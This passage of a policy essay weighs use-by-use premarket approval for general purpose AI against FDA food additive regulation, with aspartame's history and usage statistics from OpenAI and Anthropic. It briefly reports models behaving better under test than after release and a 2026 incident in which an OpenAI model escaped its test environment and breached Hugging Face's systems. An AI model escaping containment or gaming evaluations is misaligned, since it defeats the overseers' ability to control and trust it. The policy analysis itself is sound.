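# Use-by-use premarket approval for general purpose AI

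## What use-by-use approval means and how AI is released today

Under use-by-use premarket approval, a company may offer a new AI model only for the uses that a regulator has already approved. For example, a model might be able to draft contracts and answer questions about symptoms. If the regulator has reviewed the evidence on contract drafting and approved that use, law firms can use the model for it from the first day. The same model may not give medical advice, however good its advice is, until the company has submitted evidence on that use and the regulator has approved it. Without approval the use is unlawful, and nobody has to show that the advice is bad.

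A general purpose AI model can do many different tasks and go into many different products. Premarket approval is any rule that keeps a product off the market until a regulator has reviewed evidence and approved it. This is a default prohibition, meaning that the law forbids anything the regulator has not approved. Approvals go onto a positive list, which is a public list of what the law permits and on what conditions. The US has lists of this kind for food additives, and drug regulators approve a medicine for a named disease and group of patients.

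Much then depends on intended use, the purpose for which a maker offers a product ("intended purpose" in EU law). For the contract model, that is whatever the company declares and advertises. But a chat window accepts any question, so a lawyer using the tool can type in one about chest pain. A statute would have to settle whether that is a new use, a breach by the company, or a breach by the lawyer.

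### Four regimes and the burden of proof

Use-by-use approval is one of four broad ways to regulate what people do with a model. The four differ mainly in who has to prove something and when.

| Regime | Lawful on release day | Who must prove what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-by-use approval | Only the uses on the positive list | The company shows that the model is safe enough for each use | Before that use begins |
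| Model-level licensing | Every use, once the model has its licence | The company shows that the model as a whole is safe enough | Before release, or in some proposals before training |
| Bans on named uses only | Everything except the uses that lawmakers have named | Lawmakers make the case for each ban, and the state proves each breach | Before the ban passes, then after a breach |
| Liability after harm | Everything that no other law forbids | The injured person shows harm and the company's responsibility for it | After the harm |

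A positive list and a list of bans differ most in how they treat a use that nobody foresaw. A positive list makes the use unlawful until it is approved, while a list of bans leaves it lawful until a legislature bans it. ZwillGen (2025), a US law firm, noted that some American states were considering bills on the most advanced models, while others had turned to particular applications such as companion chatbots and mental health treatment. Bills on particular applications need not ban them, but they do not affect applications they do not name.

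Governments can also combine the regimes. Libertarian critics of licensing have argued that self-regulation and lawsuits can deal with harms from AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) reply in *An FDA for AI?* that these may well work, but that many industries have approval alongside liability and other controls, with some friction.

Their paper also gives the most useful definition of what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new medicines, which they call approval regulation. A regulator requires a firm to run tests before it may take a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The definition requires both experiments and a government licence, because a licence without experiments is only a barrier to entry, and a duty to test without a veto is closer to disclosure. Carpenter and Ezell class the 2023 US executive order,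 which made developers report certain test results to the government, as closer to disclosure. They also distinguish the EU AI Act from approval regulation, although it requires high-risk systems to be checked for conformity with standards before deployment.

Combining the two halves changes how firms behave. The regulator's bar for release is probably higher than the firm's own, so the firm runs more tests than it otherwise would. In medicine, the newest products also bring in the most profit, so even a rich company has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next product. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

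### From the 2023 licensing proposals to Hinton

The idea of an "FDA for AI" dates back to at least 2016, as Carpenter and Ezell cite a proposal for an FDA-like institution from that year. It came up again in US Senate hearings in May 2023. *Clip* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, described it as "an old idea" that had "got some new attention". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the AI industry, told Congress that year that he wanted an FDA-like regime to evaluate large-scale deployment and weigh its risks against its benefits.

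More detailed proposals followed within months. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities. It covered "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and considered, among other options, licensing the deployment of such models and potentially their development. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that also included licensing. The proposals that Carpenter and Ezell survey would require a licence to develop a model, to deploy it, or to run a large datacenter.

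Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, compared AI regulation to drug approval in a podcast interview on 6 October 2026. According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, he pointed out that nobody can simply make a new drug and sell it. The maker first has to convince the FDA, which takes work costing something like a billion dollars, and Hinton thought AI should face at least that much. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese account of the interview, he had recently attended a closed briefing for US senators where the approach came up. He did not ask for AI to stop, and he compared regulation to a steering wheel more than to brakes. He wanted developers to show that a system is safe before release, so that society does not have to show afterwards that it is dangerous.

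Nearly all of these proposals are about whole models. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) reports another such proposal from about the same time, in which Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international board to regulate testing, evaluation and release. A pure use-by-use regime, with a default ban and a list of permitted uses, has few outright advocates. That is a little odd given how often people cite the FDA, which approves a drug for particular conditions and does not declare it safe in general. The proposals borrow the FDA's requirement for approval before release, but they would approve whole models, whereas following the analogy literally would mean approving each use.

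### How models reach the public now

Hinton wants to replace a system in which companies, for the most part, decide whether to release their own models. OpenAI, for example, chose to shelve its GPT-6.1 Astra model over worries about whether it followed instructions and kept within its permissions. Bills of 2026 would give the US government more of a say, but the laws in force mostly require disclosure. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), one of the first state laws on frontier models, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It also requires any frontier developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report must state the model's intended uses, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, so AI law already includes the concept of intended use, but only as something to disclose.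 Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the statute as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. At the federal level, the commitments are still voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the accord as a set of voluntary safety practices. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

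Medicine, the field held back in the opening example, is a partial exception because the FDA already reviews some AI products as medical devices. That exception shrank on 6 January 2026, when the agency relaxed its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (Morgan, 2026), a physician's opinion piece, warns that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting, whereas the earlier policy would probably have required the agency's sign-off.

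### Where the drug model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell ask what conditions approval regulation needs in order to work, and whether frontier AI meets them. They take no position on whether such regulation is a good idea, even for drugs. The places where they find a poor fit are worth checking against the record of food, drug and device regulation.

A regulator must define exactly what it is approving, which is harder for an AI model than for a drug. A drug's molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but a model often changes because other firms can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or build it into software that gives it new tools. Either step can change the model's risks. This makes it hard to say when a modified model counts as a new product. It also makes it hard to pool evidence, as drug regulators do when they combine the experience of thousands of patients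 who all took the same drug. Approval by use leaves these difficulties in place and also requires the regulator to decide where one use stops and the next begins.

The harms of AI are also deeply uncertain. Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, and some, such as liver damage, have established measures and well-studied probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet attach reliable probabilities to the possible harms of AI, and there may be some that nobody has thought of. They compare red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that US regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does after release. On this point, approval by use looks more promising than a licence for the whole model, because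 a regulator can at least collect a large sample of contracts or diagnoses and count the mistakes. The history of drug approval can help to show whether such evidence is good enough and what it costs to get.

A third difficulty is that the risks can spread. There is little danger that someone will steal a drug that failed in trials and put it to another use, but thieves can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and rivals can build something similar in a country with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should begin before deployment, at the training run or the datacenter, and they think international agreement would matter far more for AI than for medicine. Riehl recounts a later incident, in the summer of 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers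 share models. A list of approved uses that applied only at deployment would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing.

The work is also divided among many firms, so the company that deploys a model may not have built it and may lack the expertise, money or inside information to test it properly. This is especially awkward for use-by-use approval because the regulator needs evidence about the model, which the developer knows best, as well as about the use, which the deployer knows best.

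Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and, perhaps above all, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They say this does not prove that approval is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and AI testing may mature too. But they concede that learning slowly is a problem when the worst outcomes may be hard to recover from.

### The argument over approving uses

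The best reason to approve AI use by use is that much of the danger depends on the use. A badly drafted contract clause costs money, and a lawyer will probably read it first, whereas bad advice about chest pain can kill someone the same day. A single decision about the whole model would be too strict for contract drafting or too lax for medical advice. Separate decisions let the contract work go ahead and focus testing on the uses where mistakes do the most damage. The burden also falls on the seller, which is best able to carry it because it has the model, the test results and the expected profit. Carpenter and Ezell note that many developers are reluctant to share information about their systems, but under a default ban a company that withholds its evidence gets no approval. Industry may also benefit. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that regulation can bring order to an unruly market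 and discourage recklessness by one firm that damages every firm's reputation, though it has ethical concerns about funding the testing with corporate fees.

However, the uses of a general tool do not form a finite list. Anderljung and colleagues point out that developers release these models through chatbots and through interfaces for other companies' software, neither of which is tied to one sector, so the models end up in many different applications. The regulator would have to choose how broadly to write each entry on the list of approved uses. An entry such as "office work" would permit almost everything, which amounts to licensing the whole model. Narrow entries would leave most harmless uses unlawful until they were approved, and many never would be, because a company will only pay for evidence on uses that earn the money back. Hinton's billion dollars might be a tolerable cost for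 approval of a whole frontier model, but no one would spend a million to show that the model can safely help a beekeeper plan hive inspections.

The gravest dangers also do not come from uses that anyone would apply for. Anderljung and colleagues worry most about capabilities such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack will not ask a regulator for permission, and a model might evade human control during a use that the regulator has already approved.

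## Food additive lists: a ban with listed exceptions

American food law has used a positive list for additives since 1958. Unless an exemption applies, a company may put an additive into food only if a federal regulation permits that use. The regulation can specify which foods may contain the additive, how much they may contain and what the label must say. This is a fairly pure form of use-by-use approval.

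### How the burden of proof moved

Before 1958, a company could add a new chemical to food without prior approval. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 prohibited harmful substances in food, but according to the National Academies, the FDA generally had to show that an added substance was poisonous or deleterious and might make the food injurious to health. Proving this was slow and difficult, and EBSCO's *Congress Sets Standards for Chemical Additives in Food* notes that companies could legally keep using a suspect additive in the meantime.

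The U.S. *Food Additives Amendment of 1958* reversed this. It treats an additive as unsafe "with respect to any particular use or intended use" unless a regulation sets conditions for using it safely and the use meets them. Food containing an unsafe additive is adulterated, and therefore unlawful. The government no longer has to show that the food could hurt anyone, only that it contains an additive not permitted for that use.

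The change matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) describes a "grey area" in which nobody has convincingly shown an additive to be safe or unsafe. A company could sell such an additive under the 1938 rule, but under the 1958 rule it must do more tests first. The FDA took this position on cyclamate, another sweetener, in 1980.

Congress did not define "safe" in the amendment. Experts had told legislators that nobody can prove a chemical absolutely harmless, so the FDA's regulations require only that competent scientists be reasonably certain an additive is harmless when used as intended. People usually shorten this to "reasonable certainty of no harm". The test does not weigh benefits against risks, so an additive that helps diabetics has to be as safe as one that makes sweets brighter.

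### What a petition has to show

A company that wants a new entry on the list files a petition with the FDA. The 1958 amendment sets out what it must contain:

1. The company identifies the substance, including its chemical composition where known. The FDA can also ask for samples and a description of the manufacturing process.
2. The company states the conditions of use it proposes, with directions and a specimen label.
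3. It supplies data on the intended technical effect, such as sweetening or preserving, and on the amount needed to produce it.
4. It describes a practicable way to measure the additive in food. Under the current rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, any properly equipped laboratory with trained staff must be able to get consistent results from the test.
5. It hands over full reports of its safety studies, including the methods.

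The FDA then estimates how much of the additive people will consume. It must consider the cumulative effect of the additive and any related substances in the diet. If the agency sets a maximum level, that level cannot exceed what the technical effect requires, even if a higher one would be safe. Finally, it publishes either a regulation or a refusal with reasons. Anyone adversely affected by the decision has thirty days to object and request a hearing, and can later go to court.

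*The FDA Food Additive Review Process* (House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight, 1995) explains that any manufacturer may sell an approved additive under the approved conditions. The company that petitions for approval therefore pays for the evidence, and its competitors can use the resulting regulation.

### The arithmetic of a safe dose

To decide how much is too much, the FDA uses an acceptable daily intake, the amount that a person can safely consume every day for a lifetime. Researchers feed groups of animals different doses and look for a level that has no adverse effect. The regulations then apply a hundredfold safety factor, because people may react differently from animals. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a report by Congress's audit office, gives an example:

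2,000 mg per kg of body weight per day ÷ 100 = 20 mg per kg per day

A person weighing 60 kg could then consume 20 × 60 = 1,200 mg a day. The FDA compares this limit with its estimate of what people will consume, and can approve the use if the estimate is at or below the limit.

The limit can change with the evidence. The FDA does not need the hundredfold factor if there are enough studies on people. In 1983 it raised the acceptable daily intake of aspartame from 20 to 50 mg per kg, relying on ten clinical studies, five from the manufacturer and five from the published literature. At 50 mg per kg, according to GAO, a 60 kg person could drink about 15 cans of diet soda a day. An international expert committee had set the figure at 40 in 1981, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) saw no reason to change that number in 2006, according to the FDA's chronology of aspartame. The limit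 is therefore partly a matter of judgement, although the difference between 40 and 50 matters little if hardly anyone consumes close to either amount.

### Aspartame, from dry foods to everything

In February 1973 the drug company G.D. Searle petitioned the FDA to approve aspartame for a wide range of uses, including carbonated drinks. In July 1974 the FDA approved only dry uses, such as tabletop sweetener, breakfast cereal, chewing gum and powdered drink mixes. Aspartame partly breaks down in liquid into diketopiperazine (DKP), and the agency wanted long-term studies of DKP before it would permit aspartame in soft drinks. This is how use-by-use approval is meant to work, since the better-understood dry uses did not have to wait for evidence on soft drinks.

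The psychiatrist John Olney and the consumer lawyer James Turner objected that aspartame might cause brain damage. An FDA task force then found problems in Searle's animal research, and in December 1975 the agency suspended aspartame's approval before sales had begun. Auditors spent more than two years checking 15 studies, which they judged authentic. In 1980 a board of three outside scientists rejected the brain damage claim but found that the rat studies had not ruled out brain tumours, and it revoked the approval. The FDA commissioner overruled the board in July 1981, more than eight years after the petition.

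That decision shows how much room "reasonable certainty" leaves for disagreement. Three of the five advisers who reviewed the tumour question for the commissioner did not think Searle's studies were conclusive. According to GAO, FDA statisticians calculated that the studies had a 90 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent increase in the tumour rate, but a 27.9 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent increase. A study would have needed 320 animals of each sex in each dose group to detect the smaller increase reliably, and one of the main rat studies had 40. Other advisers answered that very high doses made up for the small groups, because some rats had received 300 to 400 times the human limit at the time. The commissioner later told GAO that "nothing is ever going to happen" if you wait for unanimity.

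Searle filed a separate petition for carbonated drinks in September 1982, and this time approval took ten months. The FDA (1983) had to consider how aspartame behaves in liquid, whether its breakdown products are safe and how much more aspartame people would consume. After eight weeks at 20°C, 84 to 89 percent of the aspartame remained, and 3 to 4 percent had become DKP. At 30°C, only 62 percent remained. The long-term animal studies of DKP were now complete, and they indicated that people would stay within a safe intake even if all the aspartame in their drinks turned into DKP.

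During this review, the FDA raised the acceptable daily intake from 20 to 50 mg per kg. The petition would have been hard to approve under the old limit, because the agency projected that the heaviest consumers among small children could take in almost 50 mg per kg. A sceptic could say that the FDA raised the limit to fit the product. The agency's defence is that it now had studies of people consuming more than that without ill effects, which are better evidence than a rule of thumb applied to rats.

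After 1983 the list grew one food at a time. Coca-Cola and Tropicana petitioned for fruit drinks, Lipton for tea and the Shaklee Corporation for breath mints. The FDA asked for no new toxicology studies because the existing ones, together with stability tests and consumption estimates, were enough. Even so, the breath mint petition took almost three years. Later entries included frozen cheesecake, fillings for prebaked cookies and beer with less than three percent alcohol.

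By the mid-1990s, 27 petitions had produced 23 listed uses, and Searle's successor, NutraSweet, asked the FDA to replace most of them with a single general one. FDA's *Food Additives Permitted for Direct Addition to Food for Human Consumption; Aspartame* (1996) explains why it agreed. Surveys had found that people at the 90th percentile of aspartame consumers took in 3.0 mg per kg a day, or 6 percent of the daily limit, and children up to age five took in 5.2, or about 10 percent. The agency estimated that if aspartame replaced all the sugar added to food, intake would be 8.7 mg per kg, about 17 percent of the limit, so none of the remaining foods could make much difference. Aspartame became a general purpose sweetener, and the only numerical limit on the amount in food was 0.5 percent by weight in baked goods.

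| Approval | Uses permitted | Main question | Time from petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Certain dry foods | Could it cause brain damage or brain tumours? | Over 8 years, including the suspension |
| 1983 | Carbonated drinks | Is it safe in liquid and at a higher total intake? | 10 months |
| 1986 | Fruit drinks, tea, breath mints and frozen confections | Do the stability and total intake remain acceptable? | Almost 3 to almost 4 years |
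| 1996 | General purpose sweetener | Could all the remaining uses together exceed the limit? | At least 18 months |

The FDA gave general permission only after it had years of data on actual consumption, which supporters of use-by-use approval could cite in its favor. But only the first two decisions required substantial new safety evidence. Most of the later petitions repeated the same calculation for another food, and it is hard to see what the public gained from the three-year review of breath mints.

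### Delays, cancer and old additives

The 1958 amendment gives the FDA 90 days to decide on a petition, which it can extend to 180. The House committee found in 1995 that decisions on petitions for direct additives, those put into food on purpose, had taken at least 20 months on average since 1970. At the time, 295 petitions were pending, some from the 1970s. The FDA's general counsel called the 180-day limit "ridiculous". The petition for the sweetener sucralose had been pending since February 1987, although Canada had approved it in 1991 and Australia in 1993.

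The FDA was slow partly because it had moved resources from food to drugs. It also kept weak petitions open and asked for more data, because companies preferred a long wait to a rejection. Some firms filed anonymous objections to delay a competitor's product. Several told the committee's staff that they had abandoned research on promising additives because of the delays. Industry witnesses proposed automatic approval if an independent panel found an additive safe and the FDA missed its deadline. This would give the missed deadline a consequence, but it would weaken the default ban, since an additive could reach the market without an FDA decision.

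FDA's timetable for reviewing petitions is still much longer than the statute's. *Alternative Figures* (2023), by the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, quotes FDA guidance that gives an average of 24 months for a direct additive, while FDA's *Human Foods Program* page gives a target of 360 days. Most companies avoid the petition altogether. *Almost all new food chemicals greenlighted by industry, not the FDA* (2025), by the Environmental Working Group, also a campaign group, counted 10 petitions for new substances since 2000, compared with 863 substances that entered through the exemption for those "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

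The rule on cancer fails in a different way. The amendment's Delaney clause says that no additive is safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause does not mention dose, so calculations of acceptable intake do not apply. A substance that gives rats tumours only in enormous quantities is treated the same as a powerful carcinogen. The House committee pointed out that Congress wrote the clause when chemists could not detect traces as small as 0.02 parts per trillion, and recommended a study of whether the clause still made sense. The courts have softened the rule somewhat. The FDA's 1981 decision cites an appeals court ruling that the agency may disregard a negligible amount of a carcinogen in food.

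A flat ban stops anyone from lobbying the regulator over what counts as a small risk, but it works badly for anything that fails occasionally. A rule that refused approval to any AI model that had ever given dangerous advice in testing would probably refuse every model, and it would penalise the developers who tested most thoroughly.

Congress was much more lenient towards substances already on sale. It exempted uses that the government had sanctioned before the amendment, and for substances in food before 1958 it accepted experience from common use as evidence of safety. Existing uses that did need approval got a grace period. Without these concessions, much of the food in shops would have had to come off sale, but the old substances still needed checking. In 1972 the FDA hired a federation of biological societies to review 468 substances that had counted as generally recognised as safe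 in 1958. The review took ten years and found no evidence of harm for 339 and inadequate data for 34. In 1995 the FDA had still not acted on some of the findings. An AI law would also have to either exempt uses already on the market when it passed or require approval for them.

### Europe's backlog and the difficulty of removal

The EU's list, under Regulation 1333/2008, authorises each additive by food category, generally with a maximum level. The EU was stricter than the US about old additives. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 257/2010* set up a programme for EFSA to re-evaluate additives already approved. The Commission set priorities by the age of the last evaluation, new evidence, how widely companies used the additive and how much of it people consumed. Sweeteners went last because their evaluations were the most recent.

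EFSA's re-evaluation of food additives is far from finished. *Food Additives and Flavourings Panel State of Play* (Castle, 2026) reports that EFSA had fully re-evaluated 212 additives, about two thirds of the total, by the end of May 2025. Another 38 were in follow-up and 71 still awaited re-evaluation. Even a completed opinion can leave gaps in the data, and *Update on the FAF WG Re-evaluation&Follow-up* (Rincon, 2026) lists phosphates, carrageenan and gold among the additives still in follow-up in July 2026. EFSA closed nine re-evaluation questions during 2025 and had 102 left (EFSA, 2026). At that pace the rest would take about eleven years, but this is a rough estimate because some questions are much larger than others.

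Castle, who chairs the responsible panel, gives two main reasons. Old additives come without an organised file of evidence, so EFSA has to collect the data itself, and new applications, which have legal deadlines, also take up the panel's time. There is also no renewal procedure, so authorisations do not expire while EFSA works through the backlog. Smoke flavourings, which give food a smoked taste, did need renewal. In 2023 all eight renewal opinions were negative, and none of these flavourings remains on the EU list. This is only one small group of products, but expiry clearly changes who suffers from delay, because the company has to make its case again when its approval runs out. Without expiry, the regulator has to find the time and evidence to remove an approval.

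Removal is slow in the US too. The 1958 amendment requires the FDA to repeal a listing by the same procedure it uses to create one, which allows for objections, hearings and lawsuits. EDF counted five petitions from consumer advocates since 2014 to withdraw approvals on safety grounds. Three succeeded, one failed on procedural grounds and the fifth was still pending after six years. Three of the four decisions came only after the petitioners sued the FDA for delay.

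Colours have their own list, with similar rules. In early 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food, but Duvall, Sachs and colleagues (2025), in *FDA Food Chemical Regulation After the MAHA Executive Order*, note that the change applies only after 15 January 2027, which gave manufacturers about two years to stop using the dye. BakeryAndSnacks' *FDA considers new natural food color petitions as synthetic dye phaseout looms* (2026) reports that the FDA set 8 September 2026 as the date for revoking Orange B's approval and proposed to remove Citrus Red No. 2. For six other dyes, including Red 40 and Yellow 5, the government relied on an "understanding" with industry that companies would phase them out by the end of 2026. An informal deal may well be quicker than revoking approval, but the dyes remain lawful under it.

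### Stable substances, measurable doses and few sellers

The list works as well as it does partly because an additive is a stable substance. Aspartame is the same molecule whoever makes it, so studies from the 1970s still counted in 1996 and one listing could serve every manufacturer. It does break down, but chemists can identify the breakdown products and test them separately. AI mostly lacks this consistency. Models keep changing, and evidence that one company's model drafts contracts well is only weak evidence that a competitor's does.

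AI also lacks a measurable dose. Every decision on aspartame after 1981 relied on adding up milligrams from different foods and comparing the total with a limit. A regulator can count a model's mistakes in contracts and in medical advice, but it cannot add the two together, and nobody has found a level of bad medical advice that is safe for everyone. The FDA could also calculate a worst case for aspartame, and stop listing uses one by one, because people eat only so much sweet food. Nothing similar limits what people might do with a model, so a long list of approved AI uses would not show that the next use was safe, and a regulator could not move to general permission as the FDA did with aspartame.

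AI partly shares the third feature, a small number of sellers. Searle supplied 168 studies or analyses on aspartame, and Lipton and Coca-Cola could rely on that work when they petitioned for their own products. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator could examine each model once and then ask the firms that deploy it for evidence on their own uses. That would ease the problem of evidence split between developers and deployers. But customers of a general purpose model can put it to a new use by typing a different question, whereas a food company decides which products its sweetener goes into.

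## What counts as one use of a general purpose model, and how many there are

The FDA could approve aspartame for carbonated drinks because it is clear what counts as a carbonated drink. Uses of general purpose AI are not already divided into such clear categories. "Medical advice", for example, covers both a question about sticking plasters and a question about chest pain. A regulator would have to decide which differences between uses matter, and that decision would largely determine how many files it has to review.

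### The parts of a use

A workable definition of one use needs at least seven parts: the version of the model, the task, the kind of user, the group of people affected, the tools and permissions, the degree of autonomy, and the safeguards. The task might be, for example, drafting hospital discharge summaries, the letters that tell a family doctor what happened to a patient in hospital.

| Part | What the approval might specify | A change that might need a new approval |
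|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version that the company tested | The developer releases an update |
| Task | Summarising the existing record | Suggesting a treatment |
| User | Hospital doctors | Patients |
| People affected | Adult inpatients | Newborn babies |
| Tools and permissions | Reading the record | Entering prescriptions |
| Autonomy | A doctor reads and signs every letter | Letters go out unread |
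| Safeguards | Each statement links to its place in the record | The hospital switches the links off |

A sensible statute would let companies make small changes without a new application. But if the approval didn't cover autonomy, the hospital could stop reading the letters the day after approval.

Autonomy is easy to overlook because uses that differ in autonomy can share the same task description. In its June 2026 report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced and rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in its chat and Cowork products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt.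 The overall gap in autonomy persisted when Anthropic compared conversations that ran on the same model. Approving a named model for writing articles would therefore not determine how closely people supervise the writing.

Tools matter for a similar reason, since an approval written for one question and one answer would be a poor fit for the work a model can do with them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, an OpenAI agent that can inspect files, run commands and create or change documents. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10 percent of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week.

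Even a single task can be described by the user's goal or by what the AI does. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, classified the two separately. Someone with a broken boiler wants to repair it, for example, but the AI only explains how boilers work. A regulator could approve either "explaining" or "boiler repair" as the use. The AI's action is easier to test, but the harm usually comes from what the user goes on to do.

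### A summary, a coding agent and a maths tutor

A model that summarises medical records seems safer than one that suggests diagnoses, but there is no sharp boundary between the two uses. A regulator could define summarising as adding no new conclusions. A summary could then include a patient's chest pain and family history of heart disease, but not the suggestion that this looks like angina. The company could test this by checking each statement against the record. However, omissions also influence the doctor. If the summary opens with those two facts and omits the pulled muscle recorded on page forty, the doctor will probably suspect a heart problem, even though the summary contains no diagnosis. The tests would have to cover omissions too, and someone with medical training would have to judge which ones matter.

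The task barely helps distinguish harmless uses of a coding agent from dangerous ones. A programmer who wants to find security holes in her own company's software and a thief who wants to find them in a bank's are asking for the same work. An approval would therefore have to distinguish uses mostly by the agent's permissions. It could confine the agent to code that the customer owns and cut off its access to the internet. But permissions only limit what the agent is allowed to do, and the model in the Hugging Face incident escaped the environment that was supposed to contain it. The application for a harmless use, such as fixing bugs, would need evidence that the confinement holds against the model's most dangerous abilities. Much of that evidence would be about the model rather than the use.

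An AI tutor is a harder case still. A school buys one to teach maths to thirteen-year-olds, and a pupil tells it that she has been hurting herself. The company has approval for teaching maths, and counselling is a different use. On a strict reading, the default ban would make any reply that isn't about maths unlawful, even giving her a helpline number. That would be absurd, so an approved use has to include the requests that the company can foresee from those users. The safeguards in the file could require the tutor to stop the lesson, give the number and alert an adult. The company would then have to submit evidence on distressed children as well as on maths, and probably on many other subjects, because children will ask a tutor about almost anything.

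### Three uses or three thousand

Studies of real conversations give different counts of uses because researchers sort similar traffic into categories that vary widely in breadth. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) placed three-quarters of conversations in the three categories of practical guidance, seeking information and writing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorted work requests into 165 activities from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Anthropic's January 2026 report counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai, the company's consumer product.

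By most of these measures, use is becoming less concentrated. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that the ten most common activities in OpenAI's data fell from 56.0 percent of work requests in the first quarter of 2025 to 51.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, on average across 74 countries. These figures probably understate business and technical uses, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and Codex. An earlier release in the same series drew on 100,000 conversations, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

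Use is less concentrated in Anthropic's data, partly because its categories are narrower. For its March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from Claude.ai and from the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own products. The ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, down from 24 percent three months earlier. On the developer interface, the share of the top ten rose from 28 percent in August 2025 to 33 percent, so businesses that deploy a model may have a somewhat narrower set of uses than people who chat with it.

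If a regulator first approved the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, about 81 percent of conversations would still be unlawful. If those conversations were spread evenly over another 3,000 tasks, each further approval would make about one in 3,700 of all conversations lawful. Real use is less even, but the regulator would still face a very large number of uncommon uses.

Almost all of the tasks in Anthropic's February sample had already appeared in an earlier one. This is weak evidence that the number of uses is large but finite, and that a regulator might eventually get through a list of them. It is weak because Anthropic assigns conversations to tasks from a fixed government list, so this method cannot detect a kind of task that is missing from that list.

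A list of work activities also leaves out personal use, which made up 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February, up from 35 percent in November. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health and medicine was the largest subject, at one in ten conversations. A regime that required a regulator's approval for medical advice would initially ban the most common subject.

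### The dilemma of width

Even a list of 165 activities, a middle ground between three uses and 3,000, groups very different uses together. One activity, making decisions and solving problems, covers both choosing a font and choosing whom to lay off. It accounted for 21.6 percent of American work requests to ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, followed by thinking creatively at 15.6 percent and writing up or recording information at 11.8 percent. A regulator that approved just those three activities would permit 49 percent of the requests without learning what was at stake in any of them.

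Dividing uses by occupation does not work much better. In *Work at the Frontier* (2026), Chin and Richmond analysed more than 800,000 work messages from American ChatGPT users in eight groups of occupations. They classed 61.5 percent as generic, meaning tasks common to many jobs, such as writing emails. Another 21.8 percent concerned tasks from the user's own occupation, and 16.8 percent concerned tasks from another occupation. A single entry for office work would therefore cover most of the messages, and separate entries for each profession would miss much of the rest. Among legal staff, for example, 56 percent of occupation-specific messages concerned another occupation's tasks. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) found that workers come to use AI regularly for some tasks outside their occupation.

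A better approach is to let the width of each entry depend on the stakes. The regulator could write one broad entry for drafts that a competent person checks before they affect anyone, and narrow entries for advice that goes straight to patients. The beekeeper planning hive inspections would then not need a separate entry. But the approval would depend on whether anyone in the customer's office really checks the drafts, which the developer cannot see. The regulator would also still have to search generic categories for high-stakes uses, since an email can be a lunch invitation or a dismissal notice.

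### 80,000 files a year

A few assumptions are enough to estimate how much review work narrow entries would create. Suppose the regulator recognises 2,000 work activities, and ten models each have four new versions a year. Suppose also that each file takes 500 hours to review, and a full-time reviewer works 1,800 hours a year.

2,000 activities × 10 models × 4 versions = 80,000 files a year

80,000 files × 500 hours ÷ 1,800 hours ≈ 22,200 full-time reviewers

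Now suppose the regulator groups the activities into 100 classes and reviews each model once a year.

100 classes × 10 models × 1 review = 1,000 files a year

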